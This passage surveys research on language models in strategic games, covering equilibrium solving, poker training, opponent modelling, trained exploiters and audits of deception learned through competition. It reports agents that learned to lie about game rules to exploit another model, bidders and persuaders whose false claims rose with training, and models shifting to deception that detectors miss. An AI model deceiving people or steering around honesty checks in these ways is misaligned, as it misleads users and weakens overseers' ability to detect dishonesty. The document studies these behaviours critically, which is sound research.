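Instead of modelling its opponent, a model might compute an equilibrium. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with tables of random payoffs. In a zero-sum game, let $A$ be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let the model propose a mixed strategy $x$ for the row player and $y$ for the column player. Their measure adds up the exploitability of the two strategies and divides the total by twice the range of payoffs:

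$$E = \frac{\max_i (Ay)_i - \min_j (x^\top A)_j}{2(\max A - \min A)}.$$

The first term is the most the row player could earn against $y$, and the second is the least the column player could allow $x$ to earn. In matching pennies with stakes of 1 point, the row player can earn at most 0 if the column player mixes evenly. If the row player chooses the first action 70% of the time, the column player can hold them to −0.4, so $E = 0.4/4 = 0.10$. Nie and colleagues use a fairly generous standard, counting anything below 0.10 as a success.

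Qwen3.5-9B was trained only on 2×2 and 3×3 payoff tables, either by imitating exact solutions or by GRPO with $1 - E$ as the reward. The results table gives the share of games solved in at least one of four attempts, with the share solved on the first attempt in brackets. The simple rule has each player always choose the one action with the best worst-case payoff.

| Size | Untrained | Simple rule | Imitation | GRPO |
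|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 34% | 72% | 100% (100%) | 85% (77%) |
| 3×3 | 18% | 74% | 97% (84%) | 66% (50%) |
| 5×5 | 2% | 28% | 61% (33%) | 37% (21%) |
| 7×7 | 0% | 10% | 32% (12%) | 18% (7%) |

Nie and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the first, the untrained model recalls the solutions of well-known games but fails on anonymous tables. In the second, the trained models compute approximate solutions. They solve some tables larger than any they trained on, and reordering the rows and columns hardly changes the quality of their answers. But when GRPO is limited to one attempt, as the simple rule is, it does worse than the rule at every size in the results table except 2×2. Its results also vary widely between training runs, from 14% to 58% on 5×5 tables.

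The third regime begins at around 12×12, where both methods almost always fail. Length alone does not explain the failures, because the imitation-trained models still solved 95% of games when the experimenters hid a 3×3 game in a 12×12 table by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. On ordinary 12×12 games, the imitation-trained model gave valid answers to 99% but solved about 1%. Its strategies were poor even when correctly formatted, which does not fit Nie and colleagues' description of this regime as an output failure.

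This training involves no opponent, because the model writes both strategies itself. Nie and colleagues chose this design partly because updates can cancel out in self-play. If GRPO scores one answer as both the row and the column player in the same group, the two advantages are equal and opposite. SPIRAL avoids this because its two players give different replies.

### Better reasoning style in poker

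*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined models' written reasoning as well as their results. It found models misjudging their cards and acting against their own conclusions. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold and then raised.

They tried to correct this by training Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. The model first imitated about 5,000 examples that combined a solver's moves with explanations in the style of a professional. They then trained it with PPO, using process rewards from the solver for each action. The table covers Leduc poker. The chip results are averages calculated here from separate results against four conventional poker programs, with 100 games against each. GPT-4.1-mini graded the reasoning from 0 to 2.

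| Training | Chips | Game-theoretic style | Factual accuracy | Action fits reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73.0 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Solver rewards only | −59.3 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 |
| Imitation, then self-play | −111.6 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Imitation, then solver rewards | −44.8 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |

The better style came almost entirely from imitation. Reinforcement learning without imitation left the style score unchanged, while the model trained by imitation and then self-play sounded nearly professional but lost more chips than the untrained model. Some of the differences in chips may be luck, as a single hand can be worth 14 chips. The style scores are also a little circular, because Dai and colleagues had used the same criteria to select the examples for imitation. The full two-stage method still lost to all four programs, and its factual accuracy score remained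 well below the 1.56 that OpenAI's o4-mini achieved.

Dai and colleagues then built ToolPoker, which trains the model to call a solver during the hand. The solver returns an equilibrium action and figures such as the chance of winning. The average result rose to +6.9 chips in Leduc and from −77.7 to +45.0 in limit Texas hold'em, a much larger game. Against the equilibrium-based programs, ToolPoker lost only 3 chips in Leduc and 5 in hold'em, and its reasoning received nearly perfect grades. But these results mostly measure the solver. The model learned when to call it and how to explain its answer, and an equilibrium action doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

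### Modelling opponents through prompts

In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve opponent modelling without changing a model's weights. Their method, Structured Opponent Modeling, has GPT-4o keep a diagram of how the opponent seems to decide. After each move, GPT-4o suggests what the opponent may have believed and adds these beliefs to the diagram as steps between observation and action. It keeps the steps that recur most often. To predict the next move, it works through the diagram one step at a time, using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

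In one test game, several players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins. The table shows the effect of adding each part of the method against GPT-4o opponents prompted to reason step by step.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| Direct links from observations to action | 30.4% | 19% |
| Inferred beliefs added | 27.1% | 51% |
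| Rare steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| Past examples added | 25.3% | 61% |

Inferring the opponent's beliefs raised the win rate the most but reduced the prediction error by only 3.3 points. Small improvements in prediction may matter in a game won by the closest guess, or the extra steps may have helped GPT-4o choose its own number. The method also stores every step behind a correct prediction, even though a wrong guess about the opponent's beliefs can still produce one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram does not establish how the opponent really decides.

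Llama-3-8B's win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31% when it was given GPT-4o's finished diagram and examples. A weaker model can therefore use a description of an opponent that it might not have produced itself, much as GPT-5.4 benefited from true beliefs in hide-and-seek. Unlike the hide-and-seek programs, the opponents in the main tests ran on the same model as the player, which may have made their reasoning easier to guess.

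### Which models had trained on games

Three of the five projects tested models trained on games, and each tested them mainly on the game they had practised. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on hide-and-seek, Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on payoff tables (and Llama-3-8B by imitation only), and Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on poker. The results from GPT-5.4, Structured Opponent Modeling and all the activation probes concern general models. None of the projects tested SPIRAL, MARSHAL or the buyer trained to haggle over prices.

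The findings about general models may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning against opponents. Reinforcement learning changes action probabilities directly, so it could improve a model's play by teaching it to use information about opponents that its activations already contain, without improving its beliefs. It could also teach habits that win without such information. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by applying the same probes and interventions to a model before and after training on a game.

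## Tests with unfamiliar opponents and trained exploiters

Researchers can also measure how well a model plays against new opponents, without testing what it knows about them. The easier way is to choose an opponent the model never faced in training. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), for example, takes agents trained by self-play and tests them against GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The harder way is to train a new opponent solely to beat the model.

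### What a trained exploiter can prove

For the harder test, researchers freeze the model's parameters and train a new agent, the exploiter, to earn as much as it can against the frozen model. Suppose the game is a two-player zero-sum game whose value to the model is $v$, and training produces an exploiter $\hat\sigma$ that holds the frozen policy $\pi$ to a return of $J(\pi, \hat\sigma)$. Then

$$v - J(\pi, \hat\sigma) \;\le\; \mathrm{expl}(\pi),$$

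because no exploiter can do more damage than the worst possible opponent.

If a poker model that should break even loses 0.3 chips a hand to an exploiter, its exploitability is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error. If the exploiter wins nothing, the model's exploitability could still be 0.3 or more, because the exploiter may have trained too briefly or never tried the moves that work.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the test to Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. The researchers trained small exploiter networks against frozen copies of Solly from different stages of its training, with a separate exploiter for each seat. In a three-player version, the exploiter's reward dropped to about 0.25 units a round against the more advanced copies. This is probably because Solly had become harder to exploit, though its remaining weaknesses may also have been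 harder to find.

Some weaknesses can be exploited without training an opponent. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play a version of matching pennies in which the row player tries to match. Every prize is $u$ or $2u$ dollars, except that the row player gets $ku$ if both players choose the first action. In equilibrium the row player chooses each action half the time, whatever $k$ is. When $k$ was 8 and the models could reason before answering, they chose the first action in 95% to 99.7% of cases. A column player who expects this can earn at least $0.95 \times 2u + 0.05 \times u = 1.95u$ a game, 30% more than the $1.5u$ it gets in equilibrium.

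Balanced totals can hide the same problem. When $k$ was 2, Gemma 4 as row player chose the two actions equally often overall, but only because Foster varied the order of the options. The model picked the first option listed all 1,440 times, so an opponent who knew the order would have won every game.

Foster then gave the models a random-number tool and built a simple exploiter. The exploiter found the best reply to half of a model's recorded choices and played it against the other half. It earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash and the three open models. Against GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which used the tool for most of their choices, its gain was not distinguishable from zero.

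### A small model exploits a larger one

In a game with conversation, an exploiter has to learn what to say as well as which move to make. Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in Trust-and-Split. In this game, coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand in rock, paper, scissors. The smaller model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one, and its reward rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The result is an average over three runs, each of about 56 hours on a single GPU.

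The exploiter worked partly by misstating the rules. If GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the exploiter held scissors, the exploiter would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Piche and colleagues observe that its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't consider whether the other player might be lying.

The lie hurts the victim far more than it helps the liar. When it works completely, the exploiter gains ten coins worth 1 point each to it, and GPT-OSS-120B loses ten coins worth 10 points each. An exploiter whose lies always worked would average 55 points a round, only 5 more than under honest cooperation, and its victim would get nothing. The exploiter's gain is therefore a poor measure of the victim's vulnerability in games like this one.

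The greedy agents trained through self-play were honest about their hands because lying to each other gained them nothing. GPT-OSS-120B, however, responded to messages, so deceiving it earned a reward.

A run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had the same result, although the exploitation began only after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues ran it only once because it cost about $300 in fees and access to the model was limited. They trained a separate exploiter for each model, so the results don't show whether one exploiter's lies would work on the other victim. The exploiters may have learned which false statements a particular model accepts rather than how to deceive opponents in general. More reasoning might also have protected the victims.

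### Exploiters that learned to cooperate

Piche and colleagues repeated the test with frozen models that they had trained with Advantage Alignment, the method that rewards reciprocity. Over eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate. Piche and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot exploit these models, but failing to find an exploit does not prove that.

A player who strictly reciprocates can be exploited in at least the last round of a ten-round game, because it has no chance to retaliate afterward. An exploiter with the losing hand in that round could lie and take all the coins, gaining 10 points. It would hold the losing hand half the time, so its average gain over the game would be 0.5 points per round, which would be hard to see in a training curve. If the frozen models reciprocate strictly, cooperation is therefore close to the best response, but not quite the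 best.

The frozen Advantage Alignment models resisted exploitation and still cooperated. The combination is notable because a purely greedy model would also resist exploitation, as an exploiter could do no better than claim every coin too. However, the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B doesn't isolate the method's effect, because only the Advantage Alignment models had trained on Trust-and-Split.

Testing a model against a prepared set of hostile opponents takes fewer resources than training an exploiter. Arumugam and colleagues used this approach to test two models before training, after imitation, and after subsequent reinforcement learning with their safety penalties. In a bargaining game over 10 points, Gemma 4's exploitation score (lower is better) went from 0 to 3 and then to 2, while Qwen's went from 1.5 to 2 and then to 0. Imitation made both models easier to exploit, and reinforcement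 learning fully reversed this only in Qwen. A prepared set can miss weaknesses that none of its opponents attack.

### The precedent from Go

The best-known exploiters come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained agents against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. The agents were not strong Go players, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by leading it into blunders that a person would not make. Human experts learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat superhuman programs.

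Self-play on an enormous scale had made KataGo strong against ordinary opponents but had not removed the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix it by training on hand-made examples of the attack, training in repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

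The results with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano show that reinforcement learning can find weaknesses in language models too. But unlike KataGo, those models had no special training for the game, so the results don't establish whether language models that become strong through self-play, such as those from SPIRAL and MARSHAL, would have similar hidden weaknesses.

### Who counts as the best player

Without an exploiter, researchers can still test an agent against many different opponents, but the result depends on which opponents they include and how they count. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained small neural networks to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Each training run used one of five recipes and lasted 1.25 million games. The evaluation took another 1.33 million games.

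The 20 best agents also played two open language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as text and chose from the same list of legal moves. Qwen won 10.5% of its games and Gemma 13.3%. Illegal moves were too rare to explain the losses, since Gemma made 21 in 135,319 decisions and Qwen made none. The language models seldom used one of the game's strongest moves, in which a player who owes extra turns plays an Attack card to pass all the owed turns, plus two more, to the opponent. The trained agents used 31.9% of their Attacks this way, compared with 3.7% for Gemma and 0.6% for Qwen, although the prompt stated the rule. Neither language model had trained on the game, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a language model could learn it.

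The choice of training opponents had opposite effects on different tests. Recipe A starts by copying five different learning algorithms and a hand-written bot, then trains against a mixture of fixed opponents and its own past versions. Recipe A-plus is identical except that it draws the opponent from the fixed group alone at least 40% of the time. Recipe B-grpo copies six stages of a single GRPO agent.

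| Recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against the bot | Average place among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.8% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| A-plus | 7.3% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 11.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

A-plus did best against the language models and near worst against other trained agents. Of the opponents that Ananda Kumar describes as outside ones, only the language models were unfamiliar to A-plus, because the bot and the random player belonged to the fixed group it trained against. The bot is also an easy opponent, since the language models and all 20 trained agents beat it more often than they beat the random player. Each recipe used one random seed, so chance may explain some of the difference between A and A-plus.

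Which agent ranks first depends on whether agents are ranked by games won or by opponents beaten. In a round robin of 50 agents, an agent from recipe A won the highest share of its games, 58.5%, but ranked eighth by opponents beaten, with 38 of 49. An agent from B-grpo won 57.0% of its games and beat 47 opponents. The recipe A agent did much better against weak opponents, winning 76% of its games against the easiest and only 37% against the hardest. The B-grpo agent's win rate varied less, from 49% to 70% across opponents.

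Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all groups of three beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. If every match were a coin toss, the figure would be 25%. Some of these circles probably come from close matches decided by luck. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than chance would easily explain, so some of the circles are likely to be real.

The B-grpo agent's worst result, 49%, came against opponents that nobody had trained specifically to beat it, so it isn't a guaranteed minimum. The agents receive no record of how an opponent played in earlier games, so the B-grpo agent's success doesn't depend on adapting to individual opponents between games.

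### Taking away a player's options

An attacker can also interfere with the game itself. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained attackers to remove legal actions from a player before it chose. In Kuhn poker, one attacker learned to take away the option to call when the victim held a king and faced a bet. Calling with the king wins 2 chips and folding loses 1, so each removal costs the victim 3 chips. Kujur approximates the total damage as

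$$\Delta V \approx \sum_{h \in S} \rho(h)\,\big[Q(h, a^*) - Q(h, a_f)\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of situations the attacker targets, $\rho(h)$ is how often the victim reaches situation $h$, and the bracket is the difference in value between its best action and the one it has to take instead. An effective attacker picks situations that are both common and important.

Kujur compared trained attackers with random removal in Leduc poker and in versions of it with more cards, measuring the victim's average result per hand.

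| Situations the victim can face | No removal | Random removal | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Kujur emphasises that the trained attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times to 4.8 times. Most of that growth came from random removal doing less damage in the larger games. In a fairer comparison in ordinary Leduc poker, where both methods affected the same number of situations, the victim lost 2.32 to the trained attacker and 1.03 to random removal. But in Kuhn poker, when both methods removed actions in four of the six situations, random removal did more damage.

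Training under attack made the victim's results worse. A Leduc player that met the attack only after training lost 0.58 a hand, while one that continued to train under it lost 2.65, probably because its self-play opponent was also learning to exploit its forced moves. In one test, practising with randomly missing actions reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but the difference was within the margin of error.

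The damage from these attacks doesn't measure exploitability or prove that the victim's strategy was bad, since even a perfect poker player loses if it must fold its kings. Kujur suggests that deployed agents could face the same problem when they lose access to a tool or service, but the experiments did not include language models. The victims were lookup tables and small networks with at most five actions to choose from.

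### Open tournaments

A tournament tests an agent against opponents that other people designed. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one for language-model agents in games of this kind, the MindGames competition of 2025. It attracted 944 agents from 76 teams and ran on TextArena, a platform for rated games among models and people (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *TextArena*). After an open practice stage, the teams froze their agents for a final in which all ratings started over.

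One track combined Colonel Blotto, Codenames and a three-player prisoner's dilemma with conversation. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields. In Codenames, a word game, one teammate gives clues to another. The team In2AI won this track with Qwen3-8B, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on all three games against opponents of increasing difficulty. The table gives the ratings of the top three teams in the division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Every agent started with a rating of 25.

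| Team | Method | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's dilemma | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | Reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 |
| STARS | Writes code during play, no training | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 |
| RLGaming | Fine-tuning on recorded games | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 |

In2AI also won the division without a size limit with the same model, finishing ahead of a prompted GPT-5. Its overall rating there was 38.0, 0.9 above second place, which may not be a meaningful lead. The result is still some of the best evidence that a small game-trained model can compete with opponents its trainers did not choose. The opponents were not completely new, though, because teams could play many of them during the practice stage and improve their agents.

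The ratings also reflect how well models follow the rules, not just their strategy. In the final, 38.6% of Codenames games ended because a player gave an illegal clue. In2AI's model caused 4 such endings in 69 games, and its opponents caused 34. In2AI's Colonel Blotto results are clearer evidence of strategy, because only 1 of its 98 games contained an error. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program replaced invalid moves with cooperation, and only the player with the highest total won. That scoring turns a social dilemma into a contest, so In2AI's high rating doesn't show that its model can sustain cooperation.

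The separate track for Secret Mafia, a game like Werewolf, was the least informative about strategy. The winner made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129 of those games and forfeited 61. Forfeited games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. An agent could therefore rank highly by following the rules while others failed to.

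Some teams' agents also learned to beat only familiar opponents. RLGaming's fine-tuned agents overfitted to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Another team gave up self-play with PPO because its agent's play got worse.

### Matches against people

People are demanding test opponents because they can notice a pattern in an agent's play and respond to it within a game. The bargaining agents described earlier had mixed results against people. The 2017 agents did worse after reinforcement learning, while GPT-3.5 did better after self-play.

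More recent comparisons mostly involve general models without game training. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading models negotiate about as well as people with business-school training, but that models differ widely in how often they deceive and how accurately they calculate. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran more than 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions people had written and refined. They found that principles from research on human negotiation still applied, but the agents negotiated only with each other.

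People took part directly in two competitions in 2026. The GLEE Competition, held online in August, let participants either enter an agent or play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games themselves. ANAC's *HAN* (2026), a negotiation league, chose winners for subjective evaluation as well as individual advantage, and anyone can still negotiate against that season's agents.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with several leading language models in the same bargaining games. The two groups earned similar totals, although the models made more conservative offers. Purpose-built statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive offers that others often rejected. But no game mixed people with models, so the totals don't show which would earn more against each other.

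## Audits of deception learned from competition

Some of the trained agents in earlier sections won partly by misleading others, and how much this matters depends on the setting. In Werewolf and Avalon, everyone expects the players with hidden roles to lie. In bargaining, many people would forgive a buyer who bluffs about a final price, as the one Liu, Chen and colleagues trained did, but not a seller who invents a product's features. The agent that misstated which hand wins in Trust-and-Split also went beyond bluffing, because it lied about the rules. The most serious case is a model that misleads the person it works for, such as a customer who asks an assistant for advice, since that person never agreed to a contest.

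### What counts as deception

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names three forms of deception: making a false claim, hiding information, and speaking in a way that invites a wrong belief. For example, a seller whose house has no backyard can say that it has one, avoid the subject, or say that children will love playing outside. Counting false statements detects only the first form. Measuring what the buyer ends up believing can also detect the third, but this requires access to the buyer's beliefs.

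An audit also needs to measure deception before training, because deception found afterward may not have been caused by the training. *When Agents Lie* (2026) found premeditated deception in three current models that played repeated games without any training to deceive, although it relied on the models' private plans, which may not reflect how they really decided.

### Bargaining for profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle over groceries and other cheap goods. The buyer and seller sent each other a message and a price at the same time, for up to six rounds. GPT-5.2 graded what each agent said about its own price limit, giving 0 for an outright lie, 1 for a misleading but technically true statement, 2 for withholding information, 3 for being open while pursuing its own interest, and 4 for being fully helpful.

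Five models without special training already scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit but the other side didn't know theirs. One seller who could accept $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". But misleading the other side didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only 29% of the available gains as the informed seller, because uninformed buyers opened with more extreme offers and conceded less.

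The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to maximise its own profit. Across several versions of the training, the model got better deals and became less honest. The reward did not depend directly on whether the model was honest. When both sides trained together, prices moved in the seller's favour and their combined gains fell below those of the untrained models.

### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

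*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve without any change to their weights. Two agents compete for a client's contract. One of them reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions just once, after a session of five rounds.

In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can meet the requirements. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A bidder can therefore win the contract by lying, and nobody discovers the lie later.

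A second copy of GPT-4o compares each statement with the bidder's true abilities. Let $k_{ij}$ be the number of false claims in turn $j$ of session $i$, with $N$ sessions of $T$ turns each. The three scores are

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_j k_{ij} > 0\Big], \quad \text{intensity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}, \quad \text{density} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[k_{ij} > 0].$$

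The rate is the share of sessions with at least one false claim, the intensity is the number of false claims per session, and the density is the share of turns with a false claim. The table shows averages across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The prompts either did not mention deception or explicitly allowed it.

| Measure | Not mentioned: before | After | Allowed: before | After |
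|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% | 7% | 41% |
| Rate | 88% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Intensity | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Density | 48% | 63% | 67% | 76% |

Most of the deception was there from the start. Even without permission, the agents made a false claim in 88% of sessions before they revised anything. The revision then raised the density from 48% to 63%, close to the starting level of agents with permission. The gap between the two conditions narrowed from 18 percentage points to 13, although Ying and colleagues write that it vanished.

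It is less clear that deception explains the extra wins. Without permission, the number of false claims per session rose by about a tenth, while the win rate rose sixfold. The agents may have learned to tell better lies or to write better proposals. The starting win rate is also puzzling, since the two bidders together won only about one session in ten even though the client was instructed to pick a winner. The "before" density figures are also inconsistent with the rates. They come from single-turn sessions, where density and rate must be equal by definition, yet Ying and colleagues report 70% and 94% for Qwen with permission.

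Ying and colleagues tested whether strategies carry over to new contracts, but only with deception allowed. Three models revised their instructions in one scenario and then competed in nine others. After advice to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won in all nine. After advice to be honest, Qwen won in six (67%). Ying and colleagues conclude that deception generalises better than honesty, but the agents advised to be honest weren't honest. In the scenarios used to compare the kinds of advice, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session after honest advice, compared with about 3.7 after no advice. Ying and colleagues interpret this as greater rhetorical effort, although their formula counts false claims.

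### Competing for customers, voters and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used competition to update the weights of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. A second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

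The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. GPT-4o checked 1,024 messages per task three times for false claims.

| Task | Model | Gain, in points | False claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
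| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Qwen's social media posts give the clearest evidence of harm. The number containing false claims rose from about 17 to 49. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the reported death toll was 78. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate even though they also became more popular.

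The evidence from sales is weak. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on preferred messages and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. The 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. In two of the three checks, the trained and untrained models had the same rate. GPT-4o's errors could easily produce differences of this size, and a human check of only 20 pitches can't rule that out.

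El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. False claims in sales rose again, by 18% on average, but those in elections didn't change on average. So whether competition for approval increases false claims depends on the model, the task and the audience.

The training never directly rewarded falsehood, and the prompts told the models to stay truthful. But the audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't penalise an invented detail, such as a "silicone" watch case when the product description named no material. The persuasive gains carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. People who had time to check the facts, or who had used the product, might choose differently.

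### Training for accurate beliefs

These results depend on rewards that leave honesty out, and a trainer can put it in. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, did so with a measure called belief misalignment. Let $\phi$ be a list of facts, each coded 1 if true and 0 if false, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the listener's beliefs about them before and after the speaker's $n$ messages. The measure is

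$$R = \frac{\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1}{n},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the errors over all the facts. It is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth.

In the main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it isn't big, the neighbourhood isn't quiet, and there is no backyard. Suppose the buyer starts out believing that all five features are absent, so two of the buyer's beliefs are wrong. A seller who uses five messages to convince the buyer that the house is big and has a backyard leaves four errors, so $R = (4-2)/5 = 0.4$. A seller who says nothing about the features scores 0, and one who tells the whole truth scores −0.4. A seller who tells both lies and also reveals the garage and basement leaves two errors and scores 0. The measure subtracts the errors a seller corrects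 from the errors it creates, so it can miss lies told alongside useful facts.

It still matched human judgment better than four other measures, with a correlation of 0.79 over 60 conversations, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The researchers also report that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being instructed to.

They then trained Llama-3-8B in the house task. The published scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

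| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of selected conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PPO, rewarding low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice in task performance. Honesty may not fully explain the drop, since KTO, a method that learns from examples marked as good or bad, gave the same task reward when it ignored honesty. Imitating selected conversations roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

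The size of the original problem is also uncertain. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means the listener's beliefs ended as far from the truth as they began, so a score of 0.49 would not show that conversations misled listeners on average. The reduction to 0.11 would still be an improvement, because listeners would now be learning the truth.

### What a penalty can miss

An honesty reward works only on deception that someone or something can recognise. Suppose a lie raises the expected reward by $g$, and a detector catches it with probability $q$ and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$. The lie still pays if

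$$g > \lambda q.$$

A larger penalty deters only lies that the detector sometimes catches, not those it never catches ($q = 0$). Training then shifts the model towards lies that still increase its reward. Belief misalignment has this limit too. It requires a list of the relevant facts and a listener whose beliefs the trainer can query, and it understates deception when the listener is sceptical.

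One response is to train the detector as well. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to search the full record of an agent's actions for deception, while a fixed verifier checks its findings. With models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced deception in role-playing by 26% more than the best alternative tested.

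They also prove that, with a large enough penalty, every equilibrium is honest if the verifier is perfect. If a correct accusation earns $c$ and a wrong one loses $c$, the proof still holds for an imperfect verifier whose average error stays below $c/2$ on every possible record. But a verifier that always rejects a valid accusation gives $-c$ instead of $c$, an error of $2c$. The guarantee therefore fails if there is even one kind of deception that the verifier never recognises.

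Models can shift towards deception that is harder to check even without a penalty. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, first by imitating winning players and then by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. During reinforcement learning, the share of hidden players' speeches that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%, while the share that accused a player the speaker knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Other players can refute a false claim from the game's record but can't easily refute a suspicion. An audit that counted only false statements would have shown an improvement in honesty.

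### Whether the habits spread

He et al. also tested the model outside the games, on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news from a user. The untrained model lied outright in 62% of conversations, and imitation lowered this to 47%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 31% but raised partial lies, such as evasion and concealment, from 27% to 45%, so the share of truthful answers hardly changed. Training on the game therefore changed how the model misled users more than how often, and the change was in the same direction as in the games.

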